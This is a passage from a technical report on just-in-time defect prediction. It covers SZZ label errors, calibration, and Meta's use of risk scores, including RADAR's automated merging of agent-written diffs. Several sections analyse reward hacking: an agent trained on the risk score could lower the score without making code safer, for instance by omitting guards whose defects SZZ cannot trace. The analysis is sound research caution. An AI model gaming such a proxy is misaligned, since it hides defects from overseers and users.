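Ordinary gradient boosting tested on a random split appears as good as KG-Commit tested online. Random splits distort LApredict's results the least, presumably because a model with one input can't fit much that is specific to a particular month. Random splits therefore exaggerate the advantage of complicated models over simple ones.

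Test data can leak into training even without its labels. The neural network CC2Vec learned its representation of code changes from the whole data set, including the unlabeled test commits. *JITLine* (2021) reports that CC2Vec's F1 fell by 38.5% on OpenStack and 45.7% on Qt when the test commits were left out of training.

These results make it difficult to name the best model of 2025 or 2026. The highest F1 scores in the Prime Video study, 0.846 on company data and 0.771 on a sample from the same Apache collection, came from random splits. KG-Commit's macro-F1 of 0.704 is lower but is a more believable estimate of performance in use. The short label delay in that test may not matter much, since varying the delay between 0 and 200 commits made little difference to a slightly simpler version of the system.

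### Do language models use the content of an edit?

A model could score well on all of these tests without learning anything about what an edit does. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *ReDef*. They first built a data set from 22 large C and C++ projects, with cleaner labels than SZZ provides. Each commit in the data set edits a single function.

For defective examples, the researchers collected commits that a developer had later reverted with a message naming the commit. They then used GPT-4o to judge three times whether the messages and code pointed to a real defect, and kept a commit only if all three judgments were yes. This reduced 6,257 candidates to 3,164. For clean examples, they checked up to five later commits to the same function and discarded the candidate if any of those commits had a message such as "fix bug" or "regression". After another round of judgments,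 10,268 remained. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the defective labels by hand and found 92 correct, 5 ambiguous and 3 wrong. They did not audit the clean labels in the same way.

One study trained four language models on the earliest 80% of each project's commits and tested them on the latest 10%. CodeBERT, the smallest at 125 million parameters, did best, with a precision of 31%, a recall of 56% and an F1 of 0.397. This is barely better than flagging every commit, which would have given an F1 of 0.38 because about 24% of them were defective. Qwen2.5, with 7 billion parameters, reached an F1 of only 0.354.

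This is partly because the data set removes most of the shortcuts that models usually rely on. Each edit is confined to one function, and the models received no commit message, author or file history. Professional developers had also missed the flaws in the defective commits before the commits were reverted, so the flaws were presumably hard to spot.

Nam and colleagues then corrupted the information about the edit. For example, a fix might replace `use(p)` with `if (p) use(p)` to prevent a crash when `p` points to nothing. Swapping the added and deleted lines would make the edit remove the check and bring the crash back. A model that had learned what edits do should become less confident that this commit is clean. The table gives F1 before and after each corruption.

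| Corruption | CodeBERT | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Put the "changed line" markers on random lines | 0.352 → 0.353 | 0.342 → 0.333 |
| Swap the old and new function in half the cases | 0.352 → 0.354 | 0.338 → 0.339 |
| Reverse the "added" and "deleted" tags | 0.395 → 0.392 | 0.354 → 0.341 |
| Swap the added and deleted blocks in half the cases | 0.397 → 0.395 | 0.350 → 0.350 |

The largest drop, 0.0126 for Qwen2.5 with reversed tags, was the only statistically significant one. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on surface features that the corruption leaves unchanged, such as which words appear.

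F1 alone is weak support for this, because it was already close to the value obtained by flagging everything and had little room to fall. The area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, is a better measure. A random ranking would score about 0.24, and CodeBERT scored 0.335 both with the correct tags and with every tag reversed. It had learned something about which functions and edits tend to be defective, but apparently nothing that depended on the direction of the edit. If its score were used as a reward, a commit that makes a repair and one that removes it would receive nearly the same reward.

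Both models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and Nam and colleagues leave open whether larger ones would do better. A current model with access to the whole project might well detect a removed null check. Anyone proposing to train an agent on such a model's score could easily run the same test on the model first.

### What a score of 0.5 means

Training on balanced classes inflates a model's odds by the ratio of clean to defective commits. In Mozilla, where 5% of commits are defect-inducing, that ratio is 19. For a balanced score s and a true defect rate π, the corrected odds are:

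```
p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)
```

With π at 5%, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a 5% probability of a defect, which is the project's average. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 17%, and the probability reaches 50% only at a score of 0.95.

The distortion is uneven, which matters if the score is used as a penalty. Raising the score from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 0.4 to the penalty, although the real probability of a defect rises by only about 4 percentage points. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 adds about the same penalty, but the real probability rises by 45 points. An agent trained on the raw score would therefore put far too much effort into making safe commits look slightly safer.

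Shahini and colleagues measured the calibration of three published models on commits from OpenStack, where 13% were defective, and Qt, where 8% were. They then tried to improve it with Platt scaling, which uses a small logistic regression to convert a model's raw output into a better probability. They fitted the regression's slope and offset on commits that the model had not trained on. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after scaling.

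| Model | OpenStack | Qt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJIT | 35% → 2% | 33% → 2% |
| CodeBERT4JIT | 12% → 4% | 8% → 2% |
| LApredict | 9% → 8% | 3% → 3% |

DeepJIT's scores were too high across most of their range. An error of 35 percentage points and a defect rate of 13% imply an average score of nearly 0.5, roughly what balanced training would produce. Temperature scaling, a simpler repair that adjusts only the slope, made DeepJIT's scores slightly worse. It can move scores toward or away from 0.5 but not across it, and most of DeepJIT's high scores should have been below 0.5.

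After Platt scaling, most of DeepJIT's scores for commits it had classified as defective fell below 0.5, so a team that kept its old threshold would flag almost nothing. Shahini and colleagues treat this as a complication that requires a new threshold. The low scores are also reasonable, because when 8% of commits are defective and the evidence is weak, very few commits should get a probability above 0.5.

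A well-calibrated model can still miss most defects. LApredict had the lowest calibration error before any recalibration, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only 7.8% of the defective commits in OpenStack and 2.4% in Qt. Almost all of its scores were low, which was about right on average because most commits are clean. Above 0.3, its scores were too high in some ranges and too low in others. These errors barely affected the average because so few commits scored that high, but an agent would receive its largest penalties for those commits.

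## What do wrong training labels do to the risk score?

Most accuracy figures in the research come from models trained and tested on SZZ labels, many of which are wrong. How much this matters depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across commits or concentrated in certain kinds.

### Four sets of labels for the same commits

In *The impact of changes mislabeled by SZZ on just-in-time defect prediction*, Fan, Xia and colleagues (2019) labeled 126,526 commits from ten Apache projects four times, with B-SZZ, AG-SZZ, MA-SZZ and RA-SZZ. They trained a model on each set of labels, using the standard commit metrics, and tested all four on the RA-SZZ labels, which they considered the cleanest because RA-SZZ ignores the most kinds of irrelevant change. They repeated the experiment 1,000 times on different random samples, with three types of classifier.

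The first two columns of figures below are calculated as if RA-SZZ's labels were correct. Wasted effort is the number of changed lines in the clean commits that a model flags, compared with the number for the model trained on RA-SZZ labels.

| Training labels | Defective commits missed | Clean commits wrongly blamed | AUC, random forest | AUC, logistic regression | Extra wasted effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
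| B-SZZ | 15% | 6% | 0.82 | 0.79 | 9% to 10% |
| AG-SZZ | 30% | 4% | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1% to 15% |
| MA-SZZ | 4% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 | −1% to 1% |
| RA-SZZ | – | – | 0.83 | 0.79 | – |

Wrong training labels barely change the AUC, although 25% to 44% of B-SZZ's defect-inducing labels were wrong by this standard, depending on the project. The largest drop was in OpenJPA, where a random forest had an AUC of 0.75 with AG-SZZ labels and 0.80 with RA-SZZ labels. AG-SZZ lowered the AUC more than B-SZZ did, even though it mislabeled fewer clean commits as defect-inducing. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the defective commits it missed.

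Mislabeled training data increased wasted review effort more than it reduced AUC. With a random forest, reviewers would have read about 358,000 lines of clean code when the model was trained on B-SZZ labels, compared with 327,000 for RA-SZZ labels. The commits that B-SZZ wrongly labeled defective were significantly larger than those it wrongly labeled clean, so the model learned to flag large commits too readily. This has little effect on AUC because AUC counts all commits equally, regardless of size.

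Fan and colleagues also measured each metric's importance by shuffling its values and counting how many more mistakes the model made. The number of files changed was usually the most important metric whichever labels they used, but the second and third most important metrics varied more. With a naive Bayes classifier, the number of deleted lines was among the top three metrics in seven projects under RA-SZZ labels but in only two under B-SZZ labels. The rankings varied less between labels with random forests. A team that inspects its model to learn what makes commits risky could therefore draw a conclusion that is partly an artifact of the labels.

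### The test labels share the same errors

These results are less reassuring because the test labels also come from SZZ. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that RA-SZZ still makes mistakes. Its refactoring detector recognized only 13 types of refactoring, and an earlier manual check found that 8.5% of the lines RA-SZZ treated as buggy came from refactorings it had missed.

The errors all four variants share are a bigger problem. All four start from the same list of fixes, including any improvement requests listed as bugs, and none can trace a fix that only adds lines. The same mistakes therefore appear in both training and testing, so the experiment can't measure the harm they do. RA-SZZ may not even give the cleanest labels, since a refactoring-aware variant did poorly when Rosa and colleagues compared SZZ's output with developers' own statements.

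Herbold and colleagues consider wrong labels especially harmful in evaluation. They give the example of 100 items of which 25 are defective but 50 are labeled defective. If those 50 include all 25 defective items, a perfect model would appear to miss half of the defects, while a model that reproduced the labels exactly would appear perfect even though half of its warnings would be false.

### Mobile apps, slow code and outside causes

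*SZZ 误标变更对移动 APP 即时缺陷预测性能和解释的影响* (李, 2025) compared the same four variants on 17 mobile apps, splitting training and test data by time instead of at random. Labels from B-SZZ, AG-SZZ and MA-SZZ all lowered AUC to varying degrees, and the choice of variant changed which three metrics were most influential. However, labels from these three variants were unlikely to increase inspection effort, so the extra 9% to 10% effort from B-SZZ labels may not occur in other projects or with other measures of effort.

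Performance bugs, which make a program slow without making its results wrong, are harder for SZZ to trace because people often fix them far from the code that caused them. In *Evaluating the impact of falsely detected performance bug-inducing changes in JIT models*, Quach, Lamothe and colleagues collected 259 fixes for such bugs in two projects, Cassandra and Hadoop. MA-SZZ flagged no commit as a cause for 41 of them, because these fixes only added lines or changed non-Java files. For the other 218, it flagged 899 commits. Two reviewers read all 899 and concluded that about six in ten had not caused the bug. They had initially disagreed on 233, so hand-made labels are uncertain too.

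Quach and colleagues trained a random forest on the uncorrected labels and tested it on the corrected ones. Its AUC for performance bugs was 0.52 in Cassandra and 0.49 in Hadoop, compared with 0.84 and 0.87 for other bugs. The performance-bug results are probably not as bad as they look. With uncorrected test labels, the model's precision on performance bugs was exactly 100%, which suggests that this part of the test contained only commits that SZZ had blamed. If so, the AUC would measure how well the model separated rightly blamed commits from wrongly blamed ones, after it had been trained to treat both as defective.

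Correcting the training labels raised these AUCs to 0.65 and 0.79 when the classes were balanced with SMOTE, which generates artificial examples of the rarer class. Without balancing, the AUCs stayed at about 0.50 and 0.58. Quach and colleagues conclude that correcting the labels by hand made little difference overall, but they had corrected fewer than one in ten of the defect-inducing labels, so most of the noise could have remained.

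The largest reported effect comes from bugs with causes outside the code base, such as a change in an external library. In *Watch out for Extrinsic Bugs!*, Rodríguez-Pérez, Nagappan and Robles (2020) manually classified the 1,880 OpenStack bug reports used in McIntosh and Kamei's study of drift. Of these, 212 (11%) had an outside cause and 548 (29%) did not describe bugs at all. When they repeated the study without the labels that came from the 212, about a sixth of all defect-inducing labels, AUC was up to 16 percentage points higher. The gain was largest for models trained on the project's early months, and some of those models had originally done little better than guessing.

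It would be a mistake to read this as a 16-point gain from cleaner training. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues removed the labels from the test data as well, so the models also took a different test. They then built a stricter data set without the 548 non-bugs, and measured what happened when they put wrong labels back:

- Adding the non-bugs lowered AUC by up to 4 points.
- Adding the bugs with outside causes lowered it by up to 3 points in some models and raised it by up to 3 in others.
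- Adding both raised it by up to 15 points, which they attribute to overfitting.

Wrong training labels can raise a model's measured accuracy if the test labels contain the same kinds of error, because predictions that match those errors count as correct. So the study shows that a modest share of labels can change measured accuracy a lot, but it doesn't reliably show in which direction.

The paper also found that false blame was not random. Commits that SZZ had blamed for bugs with outside causes or for non-bugs differed significantly from correctly blamed commits in most groups of metrics, including size and how widely the changes were spread. In models trained on three months of commits, removing the bugs with outside causes changed the share of explanatory power due to size from 3–37% to 20–49%, and the share due to code-review measures from 2–59% to 6–26%.

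### When errors are even, the ranking survives

Let p be the true probability that a commit with certain inputs is defect-inducing. Let m be the chance that SZZ misses a defective commit and labels it clean, and f the chance that it falsely blames a clean one. A commit can get a defect-inducing label in two ways: it is defective and SZZ traces it, or it is clean and SZZ blames it anyway. The probability of such a label is:

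```
q = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f
  = f + (1 − m − f)p
```

Training fits the score to the labels, so with enough data a model learns q instead of p.

Suppose m is 0.4 and f is 0.05 for every commit. (All values of p, m and f from here on are illustrative.) Then q = 0.05 + 0.55p, so true risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 become scores of 0.105, 0.16 and 0.325. The scores span a narrower range than the true risks, so they are badly calibrated, but the commits stay in the right order. The order is preserved whenever m and f are the same for all commits and add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, every commit gets the same score, and if they add up to more than 1, the order reverses.

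This probably explains why B-SZZ labels lowered AUC so little in Fan and colleagues' experiment. When those labels were compared with RA-SZZ labels, m averaged 0.15 and f 0.06, so the scale would shrink only to 79% of its original width. Heavier noise does more harm in practice, because a weaker signal is harder to learn from limited data. Fan and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues, who flipped labels at random and found that accuracy fell significantly once 25% to 35% of them were wrong.

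Even noise in the test labels makes a model look worse than it is. Let a be the share of defect-inducing labels that are wrong and b the share of clean labels that are wrong. If the errors are random within each class, then:

```
measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)
```

Suppose 20% of commits are defective, the labels miss 40% of those (m = 0.4), and they wrongly mark 5% of clean commits as defective (f = 0.05). Then 25% of the commits labeled defective are actually clean (a), and about 10% of those labeled clean are actually defective (b). A model with a true AUC of 0.80 would have a measured AUC of about 0.70 on these labels. Published AUCs would therefore be too low if SZZ's errors were spread evenly within the defective commits and within the clean ones.

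### When errors are uneven, the order can flip

Now suppose that SZZ misses the defects in one kind of commit much more often than in another.

| Commit | True risk p | Missed m | Falsely blamed f | Learned score q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.155 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Commit A is riskier but gets the lower score. More training data would not help, since it would only make the model's estimate of q more precise. A better model might even do worse, because the order flips only if the model can use its inputs to tell the two kinds of commit apart. A cruder model that couldn't would give both the same score.

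Uneven false blame has a similar effect. In the earlier example of fixes that edit lines for unrelated reasons, f was about 0.01 for a 10-line commit and 0.39 for a 500-line one. If both commits had a true risk of 0.10 and an m of 0.3, the small one would score 0.08 and the large one 0.42.

Several kinds of commit plausibly have a high m or a high f, though the evidence for some is better than for others.

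| Kind of commit | Likely error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a check, so the fix only adds lines | High m | Strong: SZZ has no earlier line to trace |
| Has a defect that people fix in a different file | High m | Good: in the Linux kernel, over 13% of defect-inducing commits shared no file with their fix |
| Contains code that someone later reformats or refactors | High m | Moderate: B-SZZ missed 15% of the commits that RA-SZZ blamed |
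| Has a defect that surfaces late or that nobody reports | High m | Good for late defects; for unreported ones, there is nothing to count |
| Changes many lines | High f | Good: Fan and colleagues found that wrongly blamed commits were larger than wrongly passed ones |
| Relies on outside services or libraries | High f | Indirect: 11% of the OpenStack reports had an outside cause |
| Adds something the team later improves | High f | Good: 29% of the OpenStack reports, and 42% of the issues in the median Apache project, were not bugs |

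None of these studies measured m and f separately for each kind of commit, so it is unclear how often a real risk score puts two commits in the wrong order for this reason.

### What a reward based on such a score would favor

An agent rewarded for a low risk score is rewarded for a low q, which it can achieve without reducing p. For example, a commit with a true risk of 0.20, an m of 0.4 and an f of 0.05 scores 0.16. If the agent halves the true risk, the score falls to 0.105. If it leaves the true risk unchanged but writes code in a style for which m is 0.8, the score falls to 0.08, so it earns more reward without preventing any defects.

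The billing code shows how this could happen. Two versions of the refund function could both crash when `left` is zero, one because its guard is faulty (`if left < 0: return 0`) and the other because it has no guard. The natural fix for the first changes the faulty line, which SZZ can trace, but the natural fix for the second inserts a new line, which SZZ can't trace. Over thousands of past commits, SZZ would label commits with faulty guards as defect-inducing and most commits with missing guards as clean. A model that takes the code as input could learn this pattern, and an agent trained on its score would then be rewarded for leaving the guard out. The agent could learn to do this without knowing anything about SZZ, since training reinforces whatever scores well.

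The agent can also earn reward without preventing defects by lowering f, but this is less dangerous. The agent might avoid large commits, or features that the team is likely to revise later, which could make it less useful but wouldn't hide any faults.

### Correcting for the noise

One approach is to discard suspicious labels. In confident learning, researchers train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it. They then drop the examples whose recorded label looks improbable. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels*, applied this to a model that picks which line of a fix to trace. The model beat three earlier methods by 2% to 6% at ranking a root-cause line first. They also changed the neural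 network, so the filtering may account for only part of the gain, and they filtered labels for the tracing model, not for a risk model.

Filtering relies on a wrong label looking out of place among similar examples, which is true of isolated mistakes but not systematic ones. If nearly every commit with a missing guard is labeled clean, the model will confidently predict "clean" for the next one, and the filter will keep the wrong label.

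Another approach is to solve the formula for the true risk:

```
p = (q − f) / (1 − m − f)
```

This correction restores the scale if m and f are known and are the same for all kinds of commit. If they differ, each kind needs its own rates. Applying an average m of 0.35 to commits A and B gives corrected risks of 0.175 and 0.283, which are still in the wrong order. Using the correct rates for each commit would recover 0.30 for A and 0.20 for B.

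Positive-unlabeled learning treats commits labeled clean as unknown instead of trusting the label. Its simplest form assumes that f is zero and that every defective commit has the same chance of being traced, but neither assumption holds for SZZ labels.

Better labels avoid some of these assumptions. Coding agents can relabel old fixes cheaply, but the list of fixes still includes improvement requests. Afric and colleagues used a language model to filter issue reports, and on average 14.3% of their labels were still wrong, according to Nam and colleagues.

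To estimate m, people would have to inspect a random sample of commits, including those labeled clean. If 20% of commits are defective, a sample of 300 contains about 60 defective ones, which is enough to estimate an m of 0.4 to within about 12 percentage points. Estimating m separately for several kinds of commit would take a sample of that size for each kind, and the inspectors would still miss some defects. A team that used the corrected score to reward an agent would also have to sample the agent's commits, because its defects may be easier or harder to trace than those of the developers whose commits make up the training data.

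## What happened when companies let risk scores affect merging?

Meta uses its Diff Risk Score to hold back risky commits at sensitive times, to get them extra review, and to merge low-risk commits that no person has reviewed. It reported large drops in incidents, but from comparisons that weren't randomized, and it didn't report incidents for its randomized trial of extra review. A reward based on the score relies on the assumption that changing a commit to lower its score makes it safer, and none of these studies tests that.

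### Code freezes at Meta

During a code freeze, a company stops merging changes because an outage would be unusually costly or because few engineers are available to fix one. Meta originally blocked every diff, its name for a commit under review, unless the author obtained an exception. Engineers objected that they couldn't even merge changes to internal tools. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) reports that managers then appointed experts to list the risky parts of the code base, and Meta restricted only the diffs that touched them. On past data, this rule would have held back 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of incidents.

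Logistic regressions trained on records of past incidents did better than the experts' lists. The first model scored each file and gave a diff the score of its riskiest file, and a later one scored the diff as a whole. Holding back the same share of diffs as the lists, the first would have caught 56% of incidents and the second 60.8%. In both models, the strongest predictor was whether a file had been part of an earlier incident-causing diff. Meta investigates every incident and records which diff triggered it, if one did, so the labels came from those records rather than from SZZ.

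When Meta holds back a diff, its author can wait for the freeze to end, give a reason for merging it now, or ask a manager for an exception. The score also gives the author a target, since the author can revise the diff until it scores below the threshold. Abreu and colleagues report that the review tool suggests ways to do this.

### How many incidents would each model catch?

Abreu and colleagues tested their models on 181,052 diffs from July to early October 2023. These diffs caused 305 incidents. Meta holds back the riskiest 5% of diffs on weekends, 10% when an outage would have a medium impact on users, and 50% when the impact would be high. The table gives the share of incidents each model would have caught at each of these percentages.

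| Model | 5% held back | 10% held back | 50% held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iCodeLlama-34B with a separate classifier | 10.8% | 18.0% | 69.2% |
| iCodeLlama-34B trained on incident labels | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B with a separate classifier | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
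| iDiffLlama-13B trained on incident labels | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The trained iDiffLlama also worked in a second organization within the company, which had supplied none of its training diffs. It caught 21.9%, 39.4% and 88.8% of 160 incidents there, compared with 11.9%, 26.3% and 84.4% for that organization's own regression model.

Even with this model, most flagged diffs don't cause incidents. Holding back the riskiest 5% means stopping 9,053 diffs to catch 80 incidents, or about 113 diffs for each one. The score is better suited to choosing which diffs to let through than to singling out bad ones. The lower-scoring half caused only 35 incidents, about one in 2,600 diffs, compared with one in 594 overall.

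Using a score also changes the data that later models are trained on. Meta was already using a risk model to hold back diffs on weekends and during three days in July 2023, so any incidents it prevented are missing from the test data. Their absence probably makes models that resemble the one in use look slightly worse than they are.

### Two freezes in 2023

The three-day window in July was the first major test. The file-level model held back 26% of diffs. Their authors merged about a third of these anyway after choosing a pre-approved reason, and the rest, about 17% of all diffs, waited three days at most. Traffic broke records and Meta had no major incidents, though Mockus and colleagues don't say how many it would normally have in three days.

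Meta first tested the diff-level model at scale during its winter freeze, which runs in intervals from mid-November into January. The model held back 16% of diffs, and their authors merged more than a third of those after giving a reason. Compared with the previous winter, Meta merged 42% more diffs and had 52% fewer incidents, so incidents per merged diff fell by about two thirds.

The risk model is unlikely to explain all of that drop. On past data, holding back 27% of diffs would have caught 61% of incidents, but Meta held back far fewer diffs and let many of those through. The drop is also measured against the previous winter, when a freeze already restricted merging. Without a control group, there is no way to separate the model's effect from that of other changes at Meta that year.

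Meta has nevertheless expanded its use of the risk score. In an August 2025 post, Meta said it had merged more than 10,000 changes during a major partner event in 2024 that an ordinary code freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on production. It counted 19 uses of its risk tools and planned to have AI agents generate changes that reduce risk, both in diffs under review and in existing code. The post doesn't say how Meta would judge whether these changes worked. If Meta used the risk score, the agents would be working to lower that score, just as they would if it were used as a reward.

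### Predictors that gave bad advice

The published diff-level model assigned higher risk to diffs with more reviewers and to files with better test coverage. Experienced engineers can often tell when a change is dangerous, so they ask for more reviewers and write more tests, but some of these changes still fail. The model doesn't measure the engineers' judgment, so it associates the extra reviewers and tests with higher risk. Mockus and colleagues don't believe that review or testing causes incidents.

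An author could lower a diff's risk score by asking fewer people to review it. This doesn't matter if Meta only wants to predict incidents, but Mockus and colleagues decided that they couldn't deploy a model that seemed to encourage less review or testing. Many of their predictors were closely correlated, so they could replace the ones that caused this problem with little loss of accuracy.

Two models can therefore predict incidents about equally well even when a change that lowers one model's score raises the other's. A test on past data wouldn't show which one is safer to use as a target. Meta's team dealt with this by examining the coefficients and considering how developers would respond. That is feasible for a regression with 14 inputs, but much harder for a language model with 13 billion parameters.

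Even sensible-looking predictors can be easy to exploit. In the same model, a longer test plan slightly lowered the risk score. A longer plan may reflect more testing, but a developer could also add text without testing more.

### A randomized trial with the score as a goal

In 2026, Paraspatki and colleagues published a five-week randomized trial of 15,794 diffs that had scored among the riskiest 5%. Half went through Meta's ordinary review. For the other half, Meta automatically assigned an extra reviewer who knew the files or had worked with the author, and displayed a warning if the author tried to merge without dealing with the risk.

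Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason. They could also clear it by getting approval from the extra reviewer or another highly recommended one, or by adding a way to switch the new code off quickly. Reworking the diff until its score fell below the threshold also cleared the warning and removed the need for the extra reviewer.

| Outcome | Change compared with ordinary review |
|---|---|
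| Diffs abandoned | +13.09% |
| Diffs whose final version scored below the threshold | +9.56% |
| Versions per diff | +4.89% |
| Reviewers' comments | +6.18% |
| Number of people commenting | +5.63% |
| Time reviewers spent on the diff | +0.97% |
| Rejections | No significant change |
| Time from publishing to merging | +0.45% |

These are relative changes, and the paper doesn't give the underlying rates. For example, if 20% of diffs fell below the threshold under ordinary review, about 22% did with the extra reviewer and warning.

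Paraspatki and colleagues had chosen the measures in the first two rows as the trial's goals. They interpret the extra abandoned diffs as a sign of caution and the lower scores as confirmation that authors had reduced the risk. They later acknowledge that the score is a model's output and that improving it may not reduce incidents, which they didn't report for the trial.

Some authors probably did make their code safer, but the results would look the same if authors had moved part of a change into a second diff or reworded the title and test plan, which the model also takes as input. An author might also have abandoned a flagged diff and resubmitted the same work in smaller pieces, which would count toward the first goal. Each new version gets a new score, so an author who keeps making small edits has more chances to score below the threshold and can stop once a version does. The paper has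 no data on how often any of this happened.

In a second trial on 5,372 diffs from the riskiest 2.5%, Paraspatki and colleagues kept the warning and the extra reviewer for all of them but changed how software chose that reviewer for half. The better-chosen reviewers wrote 9.94% more comments and approved 7.77% more diffs, but the share of diffs ending below the threshold didn't change significantly. The lower scores in the first trial may therefore have come mostly from authors trying to clear the warning, and less from what reviewers found. The second trial lasted only two weeks and had a third as many diffs as the first, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

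The first trial would have produced too few incidents to show reliably whether the groups differed. If its diffs caused incidents as often as the riskiest 5% in the 2023 test, each group would have had about 70. A 10% reduction would mean seven fewer, which is well within the range of chance. A company could measure the effect on the score in five weeks, but to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction in incidents, it would need about 1,500 incidents in the ordinary-review group, or roughly two years of diffs at the trial's pace.

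The trial does show that incentives affect the score. Even a warning that authors could dismiss changed how many diffs ended up below the threshold, and training would put much more pressure on an agent.

### RADAR merges diffs that nobody has reviewed

Meta gives the riskiest diffs more attention and now merges some of the safest without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which reviews and merges low-risk diffs automatically. Meta built it because code was arriving faster than people could review it. Over a year, diffs per developer rose by 51%, AI agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase, and significant lines per human-merged diff roughly doubled.

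Many of the diffs come from RACER, a coding agent that does well-defined jobs such as removing unused code or simplifying complex functions. Each job has a runbook, a stored prompt with instructions and limits. Others come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit throughout the code base. Some codemods follow fixed rules, while others use a language model. An AI-written diff from RACER or a codemod normally has to pass three layers of checks:

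1. **Fixed rules.** The diff must come from an approved source and must not touch open-source code or code subject to financial-reporting controls, among other restrictions.
2. **The risk score.** The score must be below a percentile that depends on the source. P20 means that only the lowest-scoring 20% of diffs qualify.
3. **An AI reviewer.** A language model reads the change and must be able to place every part of it in a safe category, such as formatting, added tests or restructuring that leaves behavior unchanged. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Any sign of a bug, a security problem or high complexity sends the diff to a person.

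Approved diffs then wait for a set time before merging, so a person can still reject them.

| Source | Usual risk-score limit | AI reviewer | 60-day record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None | No | No |
| Codemod using a language model | P20 | Yes | No |
| RACER runbook | P20, or P50 if on an approved list | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | P5 | Yes | No |

Individual organizations can change these limits. One relaxed its limit for automated diffs so much that the score effectively had no influence and the AI reviewer made the decision. RADAR's results therefore depend only partly on the risk score.

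The 60-day record is the part of the system that relies on real outcomes. To qualify, a runbook must have caused no incidents in the past 60 days, have low rates of reverts and human rejections, and have merged a minimum number of diffs. Runbooks also have daily limits, which can rise to 2,000 diffs for those with good records. If a runbook causes an incident, Meta can block it permanently. Two runbooks that make identical changes can be treated differently if one has a history of reverts.

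A clean record is weak evidence unless the runbook has merged many diffs. At the average incident rate in Abreu and colleagues' test data, a runbook would have a 43% chance of merging 500 diffs without an incident. That chance would fall below 5% only after about 1,800 diffs. A busy runbook could merge that many in a day, but a small one might not do so in 60 days. Sixty days is also short for ordinary defects. In six of the ten open-source projects that Cabral and colleagues studied, half of the defects took longer than that to fix.

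### Were RADAR's diffs safer, or just easier?

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted the diffs it reviewed a third as often as other diffs, and those it reviewed caused incidents a fiftieth as often. According to a footnote, experts examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them.

The comparison is weak evidence about whether automated review is as good as human review, because RADAR's checks select diffs that were unlikely to fail anyway. In Abreu and colleagues' test data, the half of the diffs that iDiffLlama scored as less risky caused incidents at about one eighth the rate of the other half, without any special review. RADAR often uses a stricter limit than that, and then also rejects any diff its AI reviewer can't classify as safe. Removing unused code, for example, rarely causes an outage,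 whoever reviews it. Selection alone could plausibly account for the whole difference.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random and that the groups may differ in unmeasured ways. A fairer test would be to send a random share of eligible diffs to human reviewers and compare the outcomes. Incidents among such diffs are so rare, though, that the comparison would have to rely mostly on reverts.

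Adams and colleagues calculate both rates over all the diffs RADAR reviewed, including more than 200,000 that it didn't merge. A diff that never merges can't cause an incident, so counting it lowers the rates. If none of these diffs had merged by another route, the rates for merged diffs would be 1.6 times as high, which would raise one third to just over one half and one fiftieth to about one thirtieth. The true figures are probably between these and the reported ones, since people presumably approved many of the diffs that RADAR passed on to them.

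Meta also relaxed a limit from P25 to P50, after which RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs. Adams and colleagues say that safety remained stable, but they give the revert and incident rates only for all reviewed diffs combined, not before and after the change. They also don't give the earlier approval rate. It's therefore hard to tell how the looser limit affected approvals or safety.

RACER revises its code when a build, test or static check fails, or when a person comments on it. Adams and colleagues don't describe any step in which RACER tries to lower the code's risk score or trains on that score, which may be the most important fact about RADAR for a team considering the score as a reward. RADAR uses the score to filter code that an agent wrote for other reasons, and its low incident rate is evidence only for that use. An agent that had learned to produce low scores would get more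 of its diffs through the same filter, whether or not they were safer.

### Evidence from other companies

The e-commerce company Alibaba tested predictions on its developers but didn't let the predictions affect merging. *Effort-aware just-in-time defect identification in practice* (Yan, Xia and colleagues, 2020) compared five methods on 196,790 changes from 14 Alibaba projects, using SZZ labels. The best method, CBS+, first classifies changes as defective or clean and then sorts them for review. If reviewers could read only 20% of the changed lines, CBS+ would find 48% of the defective changes with a precision of 37%. Reviewing the smallest changes first would find 66%, but reviewers would have to go through about 164 clean changes before reaching the first defective one, and developers would probably stop long before that. With CBS+, they would go through about five.

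Yan and colleagues then ran CBS+ on a month of changes in one project. They left out 11 changes already known to be defective, and the tool flagged 33 of the rest. Five of the project's developers looked at each flagged change and voted on whether it was defective. They judged 11 to be defective and 21 to be clean, and disagreed about one.

A precision of one third is reassuringly close to what we'd expect from the tests on past data. But a change counted as defective if at least two developers thought it might cause trouble and fewer thought it was clean, so the figure is based on opinions, not confirmed defects. The developers didn't review any unflagged changes, so we can't tell from the study how many defects the tool missed. The code they reviewed had also been written by people who weren't trying to get a low score.

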